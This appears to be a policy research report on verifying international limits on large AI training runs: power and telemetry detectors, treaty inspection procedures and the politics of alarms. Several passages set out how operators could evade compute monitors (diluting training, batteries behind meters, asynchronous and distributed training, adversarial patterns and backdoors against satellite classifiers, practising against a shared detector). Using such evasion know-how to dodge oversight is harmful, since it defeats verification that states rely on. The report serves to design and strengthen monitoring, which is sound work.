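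| Sensor | Type of evidence | Worst detection rate | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry (Rahman and Tajdari) | Recordings from nine types of chip | 43% in the held-out test, 6% before the classifier had seen any disguise from that round | Not measured |
| Power cable, classifier (Gargiulo and Kulp) | Recordings from one H200 | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the extra rule | 28–69% fewer tokens per second |
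| Power cable, one-class model (Kimpson) | Recordings from one H200 | At least 99.9%, against disguises that did not adapt to the model | Not measured |
| Facility meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulated power readings, with costs from training a small real model | 27% of five-minute windows, 87% of runs within a day | 81–93% more compute |

The detection rates cannot be used to rank the sensors, because the researchers used different disguises and observed them for anything from five seconds to a day. A more important gap is that Rahman and Tajdari did not measure the cost of the disguises that worked best. They conclude that diluting training with other work, or padding it with idle time, would be uneconomic at frontier scale. That is plausible for their most extreme disguise, which left the chip idle 95% of the time and would make a run take about 20 times as long.

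### Slower training and poorer learning

The two slowdowns in the table are in different units. A run that processes 28% fewer tokens per second needs about 1.4 times as much chip time, and one that processes 69% fewer needs about 3.3 times as much. A run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 H100 chips would therefore take 32 to 75 days instead of 23.

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the undisguised run costs about $110 million and the slowest disguised one about $360 million, which a government could afford. Time and chips are harder to get than money, especially for a project limited to the chips it managed to hide.

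Lost throughput means the chips process fewer training tokens per second because they sit idle or do other work. The model still learns as much from each token, so the operator can make up the loss with more chips or more time. The loss may also be smaller than it looks if the other work is useful. In the hidden run that was hardest for Kimpson's monitor to distinguish from declared work, training shared a chip with declared inference and used the capacity left over. An operator with real customers might lose very little that way, although the monitor did flag the run.

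Lost learning efficiency means the chips work at full speed but the model learns less from each token, so the operator needs more training operations to get the same model. If the disguise adds 93%, a run that would have taken 10²⁶ operations takes 1.93 × 10²⁶. The extra operations all use energy and count towards a limit on compute.

Measuring only speed can miss the harm a disguise does to learning. The disguise that worked best against the facility meter did not slow the chips, and its harm appeared only when Kimpson and colleagues trained a model with it. Gargiulo and Kulp measured speed but not learning, so they may have underestimated how much their disguises hinder training. The table also understates the slowdown from the disguise that was hardest to detect, because Gargiulo and Kulp compared its speed with that of full fine-tuning. The disguise hid a light form of fine-tuning, which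 normally runs much faster and is of limited use to someone building a frontier model from scratch.

If an operator needs a separate disguise for each of two sensors, the slowdowns multiply. A disguise that takes 1.4 times the chip time, combined with one that takes 1.8 times the compute, makes a run about 2.5 times as long. Rahman and Tajdari expect slowdowns to build up this way across several layers of monitoring. Nobody has tested this, though, and a single disguise might work against two sensors.

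### Does physics favour the verifier?

Rahman and Tajdari also note that training on a token takes about three times as much energy as only reading it, because training requires a backward pass. An operator can move that energy around or train less, they argue, but cannot remove it without giving up the weight updates.

This is true for each token, but a power meter does not count tokens. Training on one token uses about as much energy as reading three, so the ratio helps only if the verifier has an independent way to know how much inference the site did.

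Even then, energy is a loose guide to computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues arrive at their worst case of 116% by taking the smaller of two limits on hidden work, each a share of the machine's full capacity:

energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The declared work could plausibly have used anywhere from r_low to r_high joules per operation, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The term b allows for uncertainty about the machine's idle power, and γ is how many times faster the hidden work could run in a simpler number format.

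The energy limit exists because the verifier must accept any reading that honest work could have produced. If the declared work used less energy than the highest such reading, the operator can use the difference for something else. The capacity limit is set by the machine time that the declared work leaves free.

On an A100 chip, the researchers measured 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a declared operation and 0.51 for the hidden operation that used the least energy. With b = 0.26 and γ = 2, the worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of the machine. Both limits are then about 116%.

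That figure is a generous estimate of what an operator could hide. The hidden operations that used the least energy in the measurements multiplied zeros, which does not train a model. In a direct test, two runs used the same energy even though one did extra work equal to 41% of the machine's capacity. However, the extra work used a number format that Kimpson and colleagues consider unsuitable for training a frontier model from scratch. If hidden training has to use the usual formats, the limit falls from 116% to 66%. It falls to 23% if the verifier can also re-run the declared work on similar hardware.

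Re-running helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, because a chip uses more energy per operation at higher speeds. Otherwise, the limit on hidden work in any format stays at about 100%. Verifiers have no practical way yet to measure the clock speed without trusting the operator, though the researchers suggest that an antenna beside the rack might work.

Even 23% of a large site is a lot of computing capacity. If the figure held for 100,000 H100 chips, the hidden share could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days. Checking the declared work may be more promising, because the capacity limit in the formula falls to zero when that work fills the machine. If a verifier could confirm that the declared work really ran and kept every chip fully busy, there would be no capacity left for hidden work. Few real sites stay fully busy, however, because customers' demand rises and falls.

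### When the operator has a copy of the detector

A cloud company can keep its classifier secret from its customers, but rival states would find it much harder to keep one secret from each other. Baker and colleagues propose monitoring devices that both sides vet, because a state will not let a rival install a sealed device in its data centres without checking that the device cannot be used to steal secrets.

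A state that has examined the detector can test disguises against its own copy without risking a real alarm, so white-box evasion becomes the normal case. Retraining the classifier on new disguises would also be harder than in the telemetry experiment, because both sides would probably have to approve each new version, including the side whose disguise it was meant to catch. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether further rounds of retraining would make the classifier resistant to white-box attacks in general, or whether a white-box attacker can always find another weakness.

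Cryptographers have long assumed that an enemy knows everything about a cipher except the key. A treaty detector should likewise work against an operator who knows nearly everything about it. The facility meter study by Kimpson and colleagues comes closest to this standard, since they kept only the random noise in the readings from the operator.

If a project's operator understands how a detector works, the detector has to rely on traces that are hard to suppress. How busy a chip looks and how much memory it uses are poor choices because the operator can change them fairly easily. Weight updates are a better choice because the operator can shrink them or spread them out but can't train a model without them.

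The difficulty of hiding the training cadence falls in between. Breaking up the cadence inside the computation makes learning less efficient, but a battery between the chips and the meter can hide it without slowing the training. Where the sensor is placed can therefore matter as much as which trace it measures.

### Fooling an image classifier

An operator can try to mislead analysis of satellite images in several ways. Camouflage conceals a feature, such as a row of cooling units, from both people and software. A decoy makes an innocent building look suspicious. An adversarial pattern is a marking that makes a neural network misread an image, though a person might see only an oddly painted roof.

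*The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) treats attacks of this kind as a threat to the automated analysis of satellite images. It cites research on physical attacks against software that detects objects from the air, and on backdoors in networks trained on satellite images. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that someone plants in a classifier, often through its training data, so that the classifier makes a chosen mistake whenever a certain mark appears. Both sides would want to check a shared classifier for backdoors, which is another reason neither could keep it secret.

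Paint and netting cost almost nothing compared with a data centre. A pattern might fail when the light, angle or sharpness of the image changes, so the operator could not count on it working on every satellite pass. But in a search of a whole country, people check only the places the classifier flags, so a pattern that fools the classifier also keeps the image away from an analyst who might have noticed the paint. Verifiers could reduce this risk by having people check a random sample of unflagged places, or by running a second classifier of a different design.

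Decoys waste the verifier's time. The nationwide search for oil refineries produced 1,452 false alarms even without decoys. A state could deliberately cause false alarms in a search for AI projects by putting rows of fans beside ordinary warehouses, though it would need many of these decoys to overwhelm a well-staffed inspectorate.

Several sensors together are harder to fool than one. Painting a roof does not change the heat a building gives off or the electricity it uses, and a warehouse with dummy fans still looks cold in a thermal image. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, report that combining thermal images with AI has shown early promise for finding nuclear sites, but that concealment still makes automatic detection difficult. They also point to the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban, which combines measurements of seismic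 waves, sound in the air and under water, and radioactive particles to tell explosions from earthquakes.

Each additional sensor raises the operator's costs only if evading it takes separate work. Building underground, for example, may hide a site from both ordinary and thermal cameras, but it does not hide shipments of chips.

### Traces that fade without any disguise

Some changes in technology weaken the traces even though nobody adopts them in order to hide. Allison and Herzog describe a similar problem in nuclear verification, where technologies that make a weapons programme easier to conceal, such as 3D printing and general-purpose AI, improve steadily because they have commercial uses. Detection tends to improve in bursts after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. Allison and Herzog subtract a score for detection from a score for concealment and simulate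 how the gap changes. They chose the starting scores of 50 and 20 themselves, so the model illustrates how the gap could change but doesn't predict whether concealment or detection will end up ahead. AI verification has the same imbalance, since companies already smooth their power use to protect the grid.

Training across many sites could have a larger effect. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes the main method, DiLoCo, which dates from 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and then the sites average their changes. If they average every 100 steps instead of every step, the traffic between them falls about a hundredfold, and ordinary internet connections may be fast enough.

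Developers can have honest reasons to train this way. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) proposes using idle chips at many institutions, partly because much useful data is private and its owners do not want to send it elsewhere. The sites would have different chips, memory and software, so a classifier would also have to recognise training on a wider range of equipment.

Spreading a training run across sites makes each site smaller and harder to find. It also weakens the cadence at each site's meter, because fewer chips work in step there. A sensor on a chip should be less affected, because each chip still performs backward passes and weight updates. But the verifier has to know where the chips are before using such a sensor.

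Ansari cites companies that have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents. These models are still small. By a standard estimate of six operations per weight per token, training a 10-billion-weight model on an assumed trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. Ansari also quotes researchers who find it unclear whether this method can keep up with the frontier, but warns that if the method keeps scaling, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. Mueller, the most sceptical author Ansari discusses, considers AI computing simply distributed computing and thinks that governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure. This overstates what it would take to limit the largest runs, which still need an enormous number of chips, wherever those chips are.

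Asynchronous training would affect the facility meter's readings more directly. If groups of chips stop waiting for each other after each step, their power use no longer rises and falls together, and the fluctuations mostly cancel in the site's total. Kimpson and colleagues exclude such training from their study, so their figures for the cost of hiding do not apply to it. If asynchronous methods became standard for other reasons, an operator could evade the tracker at no extra cost.

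Better algorithms weaken almost every trace by making the training run smaller. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to algorithmic progress. Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The reporting rule that the United States had until January 2025 would not have covered those models.

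The next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Plan A in particular would publish new algorithms on the assumption that every cluster large enough to exploit them is being monitored. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers most of the year's models but not all, so the strongest may have used more compute. That is fair, but the problem remains, because some of the models below the threshold did advance the frontier. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A hidden project would need chips for its experiments as well as for the final run, so a verifier could look for more compute than the final run alone would use.

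Algorithmic progress also offsets the extra compute that hiding requires over time. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as estimated earlier, six or seven months of progress would make up for the compute added by a disguise that needs 81% more, and about 13 months would make up for one that takes 3.3 times the chip time. With the same chips and access to the same algorithms, a hidden project would therefore reach a given capability roughly half a year to a year after an open one.

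A limit on compute would have to fall every year to keep pace with better algorithms. Kaplan discusses a different kind of limit, proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which companies would base partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and it leaves out whatever the model learns later through reinforcement learning. A fixed limit on loss would not loosen as algorithms improved, but verifiers would need access to the model to check it, because they could not measure loss with a power meter or a satellite.

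## What part could a classifier play in an agreement between rival states?

A classifier that misses some violations and raises many false alarms can still be useful if the agreement doesn't rely on it too heavily. Analysts could use an alarm to decide where to look. An alarm could also give the verifier the right to an inspection that both sides agreed to in advance. The most ambitious use would be to treat an alarm as proof that a state has cheated.

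| Role of an alarm | Accuracy | Explanation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing analysts' attention | Few missed violations. Half the alarms can be false if each takes only minutes to check | Very little, because the analyst looks at the underlying data | The verifier's own staff have to find it useful |
| Triggering an agreed inspection | A false-alarm rate measured at honest sites and low enough for the number of visits the agreement allows | The time, the place and the pattern in the data, so that the accused state can respond | Both sides have to accept the detector before the agreement starts |
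| Proving a violation | Almost no false alarms, even on legitimate work that nobody has recorded | A full account that a sceptical third country could check | Other governments have to believe it while the accused state denies it |

Nuclear inspectors already use machine learning to help decide what to examine. The IAEA compares what a state reports with what inspectors collect and with other information, such as news and scientific papers. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the agency's database of public sources, which gathers new items twice a day and uses AI to rank them by relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard each item, which takes them between five minutes and an hour a day. Krawec suggests a similar public database for AI, which researchers could build without any state's consent.

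None of the classifiers tested in 2026 comes close to proving a violation. The detector at the facility meter responds to any load with the right rhythm, and Kimpson's one-class model shows only that a chip is doing something undeclared. Proof would have to come from what inspectors found afterwards, such as unlisted chips, the records of a training run or the model itself.

### A learned model in the test-ban network

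Treaty monitors' most extensive experience with a learned model comes from the network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty has been signed by 187 states but is not yet in force. CTBTO, the organisation that prepares for it, had 293 certified monitoring stations at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Many of them record vibrations in the ground, and software then has to work out which vibrations at different stations came from the same earthquake or explosion.

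This is difficult because up to 90% of what the stations detect is noise. In 2013, Arora, Russell and Sudderth, in *NET-VISA*, reported that the existing software missed nearly a third of the events of interest and that about half of the events it listed were not real. Their replacement searches for the set of events, x, that gives the largest value of

P(x) × P(y | x)

Here y is everything the stations detected. P(x) is the probability of the events before considering the detections, based on how often and where earthquakes happen. P(y | x) is the probability of those detections if the events took place. An event is less probable if a nearby station should have detected it but didn't. The model assigns most of the probability to places where earthquakes have happened before, but it spreads a thousandth evenly over the globe, so it can still detect an explosion in a place with no history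 of earthquakes.

In a test on seven days of data not used to train it, NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events than the old software and added no more false ones. CTBTO kept the old software, but from January 2018 it also used NET-VISA to suggest extra events after analysts had reviewed the usual list. In *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, Ali, Qorbani and colleagues compared 1,200-day periods before and after the change. Analysts saved 4.6% more events with the suggestions, or about seven more a day. The gain was much smaller than 60%, probably because analysts had already been finding many of the events that the old software missed. In 2025, the signatories' technical working group approved NET-VISA's list as the starting point for the analysts' work.

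People still review the events, and the CTBTO leaves it to governments to judge what they mean. A secretariat for an AI agreement could also report anomalies without accusing anyone. Its classifier would have less to learn from, however, because large AI projects are rarer than seismic events, which Arora and colleagues estimated at 4.6 an hour, or about 40,000 a year. States might also disguise their projects, a problem that does not arise with earthquakes.

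### From sensor to finding

Suppose a state has declared that a data centre is for inference only, and the agreement puts a sealed power meter at its input. The detector's running total of evidence then passes the alarm level. The verifier's staff first look for a fault by checking the seals and the meter's clock, and by confirming that the detector still flags a known recording of training. Then they compare the alarm with what the state has declared about the site's chips and its work that week.

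If they find no fault, they ask the host state for an explanation. The test-ban treaty, in the text published by CTBTO (2023), calls this step consultation and clarification and describes it before the rules on inspections. States should try it first whenever possible, but they have the right to request an inspection without it. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) points out that this step has received far less attention than sensors and inspections.

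The host might answer that it was testing a model on a large batch of prepared questions, which could make the chips work in step. It could support this by running the same job again while the meter records. If the same rhythm appears, the verifier has a plausible innocent cause and a new example of permitted work. The verifier would still want records showing that the job ran at the time of the alarm, because an operator could prepare a job with the right rhythm as an alibi.

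If the host refuses, or its explanation is inadequate, another member state can request an inspection. Under the test-ban treaty, at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council must approve, and inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. A commentary by CTBTO (2013) lists managed access among the stages of an inspection. Managed access lets the host cover equipment or close off rooms to protect secrets, but the host must try to answer the inspectors' questions in some other way. In a data centre, inspectors might count the chips, look for a battery behind the meter, and have a random sample of the week's work re-run on computers that both sides trust. They would report what they found, and the member states would decide whether it was a violation.

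A training run could finish before inspectors arrive. A run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 H100 chips lasts about 23 days. If the detector needs one day, the host takes the two days the test-ban treaty allows for clarification, and inspectors arrive six days later, the run is already about two fifths complete. A run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations on the same chips would be over. Daley warns that a system gives information but no warning if it catches a run only after someone has copied the finished model. Daley therefore wants a rapid challenge process with escalating consequences, such as extra inspections and then the loss of market access.

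### Who controls the detector

The operator could contaminate the classifier's training data if it were recorded on the operator's own chips, and data recorded on the verifier's chips might not match the operator's hardware. The two sides could instead set up a jointly guarded cluster with both countries' chips, where each would run permitted work and disguised training in front of the other. A state that planned to cheat would still withhold its best disguise, so tests on the cluster would probably overstate the detection rate.

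A joint secretariat could hold the approved version of the detector and give each government a copy. The CTBTO similarly shares analysis software as well as data with its members. In one recent trial, 25 national data centres tested an analyst interface that the United States had provided. A government could use its copy of the detector to check an alarm for itself, but one that was cheating could also use it to practise evading detection.

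A government could also run a private classifier on the same data. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Putting the CTBT into practice* notes that the test-ban treaty allows states to use data from their own technical means. A cheating state can't practise evading a detector it has never seen. But a rival would have little reason to believe the detector's alarms, so they would mainly serve to suggest where to look next under the agreed procedures.

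Joint testing could begin before there is a treaty. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the test-ban monitoring system. AI changes too quickly for such a long process, so Daley proposes short testing cycles, perhaps starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises.

Updates to an AI detector would need a faster approval procedure than NET-VISA's. NET-VISA was approved as the analysts' starting point sixteen years after the project began. At the last stage, a group of experts reviewed six presentations on the change before the states' working group accepted it. An AI detector that took sixteen years to approve would be many generations of chips out of date.

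Giving each side a veto over updates could be worse still, because a state could keep the detector at a version it already knew how to evade. In 1961, the Soviet Union insisted on a veto over any inspection and control of a nuclear test ban, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The parties could instead agree in advance on a test for new versions, and let any version that passed take effect unless most of the technical body objected.

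An accused state has to know what caused an alarm to contest it. The detector at the facility meter can show the cause because it finds a specific path through time and frequency. It might report a rhythm near 0.8 hertz between two and nine on a Tuesday morning, which the state could compare with its own records. A random forest mainly gives a share of votes, which is much harder to contest. A slightly less accurate detector might therefore be better for triggering inspections if its alarms are easier to explain.

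The accused state should also be able to have the meter examined and the recording analysed again, but it should not be able to end the matter by staying silent. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, refusing to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

### Why a state might refuse the sensor

The signals used to detect training can also reveal a model's design. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2022) placed a $3 magnetic sensor by the power cable of a graphics chip running a neural network, and could work out the type, order and width of the network's layers from the signal. They did not recover the weights, but the design is itself valuable. Gargiulo and Kulp put their coil in much the same place to detect training, so a state might reasonably refuse to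 let a rival install thousands of these coils.

A slow meter at the edge of the site reveals much less, because a chip can compute many layers of a model between readings. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes this coarseness as a possible advantage for international cooperation. At the meeting, Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp discussed early work on classifying workloads from a chip's power without leaking secrets. The coil could also take far fewer readings with little loss of accuracy, but it is unclear how much of a model's design an attacker could still recover from them.

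Even a slow meter shows when a training run starts and stops, how long each step takes and how often the hardware fails. Daley worries about what a rival could infer by combining such data with satellite images and data on hiring and purchases. The rival may also store the data and analyse it years later with better tools.

Processing the readings on site would limit this, because a sealed computer next to the meter would run the detector and only the result would leave the building. At ten readings a second and 16 bits per reading, the raw recording is about 14 million bits a day, whereas a daily "alarm" or "no alarm" is a single bit. Scientists who study warhead inspections use the term "information barrier" for a similar arrangement, in which a sealed instrument measures a warhead's radiation but shows only a green or red light. The host would need to be sure that the box contained no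 hidden transmitter. Partly for this reason, researchers at the May workshop suggested open-source sensor designs, which each side could examine.

But the less information leaves the site, the harder it is to resolve a dispute. With one bit a day, the verifier can't tell a training run from a badly tuned power controller, and the host has no specific evidence to rebut. A possible compromise is to keep the raw recording on site in encrypted storage that opens only after an alarm, and only with keys from both sides. Each day the box would also send out a digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match the recording if anyone changed it later.

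Daley uses "filterability" for the general requirement that monitoring separate evidence of compliance from everything else it could reveal. The inspected state must be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. Daley considers it still a conjecture that anyone can achieve this for large AI sites against a determined state.

### Three inspections or seven

The conflict between assurance and secrecy helped defeat a full ban on nuclear tests in 1963. After years of argument over the number of inspections, the two sides were still divided between three a year and seven. In August 1960, according to Time's *World test ban chronology*, the Soviet Union had proposed three and the United States 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer the following year, saying the West wanted inspections only to send in spies.

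In late 1962, the American negotiator Arthur Dean held two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviet side came away believing that the United States would accept two to four inspections. President Kennedy wrote back to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that Dean had mentioned only a number between eight and ten, which was already a concession from the earlier demand for 12 to 20. By July 1963, Khrushchev was refusing any inspections.

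In September 1962, scientists from both countries had endorsed automatic seismic stations, which became known as "black boxes". Khrushchev mentioned two or three stations, but Kennedy told him that it would take many more. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought that the stations could not replace inspections because so little was known about earthquakes in the Soviet Union. A power meter at a data centre would have the same weakness today, because without recordings from large sites doing only permitted work, neither side can say how often such work would set off an alarm.

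A fixed number of inspections also determines how accurate the trigger has to be. If a country has 1,000 monitored sites and allows seven visits a year, the verifier can visit every flagged site only if no more than 0.7% of sites raise a false alarm in a year. The facility meter's day-long test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. At that rate, restarting the test every day at 1,000 sites would produce about 550 false alarms a year, and the verifier would have to resolve nearly all of them through clarification. The 1996 treaty has no yearly quota, and members of its executive council vote on each request. That seems a better model for AI, since nobody yet knows how many alarms to plan for.

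### Doubts about the evidence and the people who use it

Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation* (2021) quotes practical objections to NTI's search for nuclear smuggling networks from Edwin Lyman, a nuclear safety expert at the Union of Concerned Scientists. Lyman accepted that machine learning had proved useful in certain limited cases, but expected that people who knew about the technique might change their behaviour to avoid detection. Lyman also did not think the study had shown that the benefits outweighed the costs or that the technology was ready for wide use.

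The details of the project support some of this caution. Six of the ten companies and people that the US government put on its export control list came from an exercise that relied heavily on analysts, who started with 55 known buyers for Pakistan's nuclear programme, identified their foreign suppliers, and looked for other Pakistani companies that used the same suppliers. The other four came from an autoencoder, a learned model trained on shipments by companies with no known links to weapons programmes, which flagged shipments that looked different. Experts screened those flags before any of the four were listed. The ten listings are therefore weaker evidence for machine learning than they first appear, though they are good evidence for combining software with analysts.

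Ernest Moniz, NTI's co-chair and a former US energy secretary, defended the method mainly as a deterrent. A smuggler who can't tell which shipment will attract attention has to take more care with all of them. This is a fair argument about smugglers, who can give up if the business becomes too risky, but it is less convincing for a state that considers a secret AI project vital to its security.

Other critics, including Dodge and Hochberg in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), object to the whole idea of such agreements. Their publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy, has published the argument that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over the chips, factories, energy and talent behind it. The argument has force against a limit on AI in general, but less against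 a limit on very large training runs, because these need chips and power that a verifier can at least try to count. Daley accepts that such a limit covers only a warning sign, not what a model can do.

Even good evidence may not lead to action if officials don't want to believe it. A government that fears a confrontation, or has staked its reputation on the agreement, can dismiss an alarm as a calibration error. The AI Futures Project's own list of ways that Plan A could fail includes regulators who defer too much to companies and decision-makers who underestimate risks because they want their projects to succeed. A classifier's alarms are especially easy to explain away because they nearly always have a possible innocent cause.

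Opponents of an agreement can exploit the same uncertainty. During the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but Daley recounts how they could assume the best conditions for cheating and then treat any remaining risk as unacceptable. Daley expects similar arguments over AI and describes how they could escalate. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain. Critics in the rival country then demand more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying.

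Alarms would be harder to ignore or exaggerate if the parties agreed in advance which ones require an explanation and how long the host has to give one. Sending the results to many governments would also prevent one cautious government from suppressing them.

Baker and colleagues reply more broadly that verification should not depend on any one kind of evidence. They describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. If three layers each had an even chance of exposing a project and failed independently, at least one would expose it seven times out of eight.

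The layers' failures may not be fully independent. Intimidating a project's staff, for example, weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and makes it harder for foreign intelligence services to recruit sources. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the three layers that rely on hardware need more research before they could withstand a determined state. Even so, combining layers answers the sceptics better than a more accurate classifier would. An official can blame one alarm on a faulty meter, but would find it much harder to explain an alarm, a shortage of chips at the declared sites and an engineer's testimony together.

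### Where diplomacy stands

By early December 2026, published accounts showed no international text on AI that provided for detecting hidden projects by technical means. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and that China's account said AI should remain under human control. Neither account gave details of how one side would check on the other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) found no mention of it in the written statements after the talks.

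The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, has the most specific commitments. The Next Web (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The agreement sets no common limits on risk, so there is no threshold to enforce with a detector, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

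Two other initiatives could allow for detection. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A week later, Britain announced that it would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The plan covers human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Independent checks could in principle include meters and inspections, but so far the term could equally mean auditing a company's paperwork.

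The United States and China have one arrangement that a future verifier could build on. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that after an earlier summit in September, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Either government could use such a channel to ask the other to explain a classifier's alarm, long before the two agreed on sensors or inspections.
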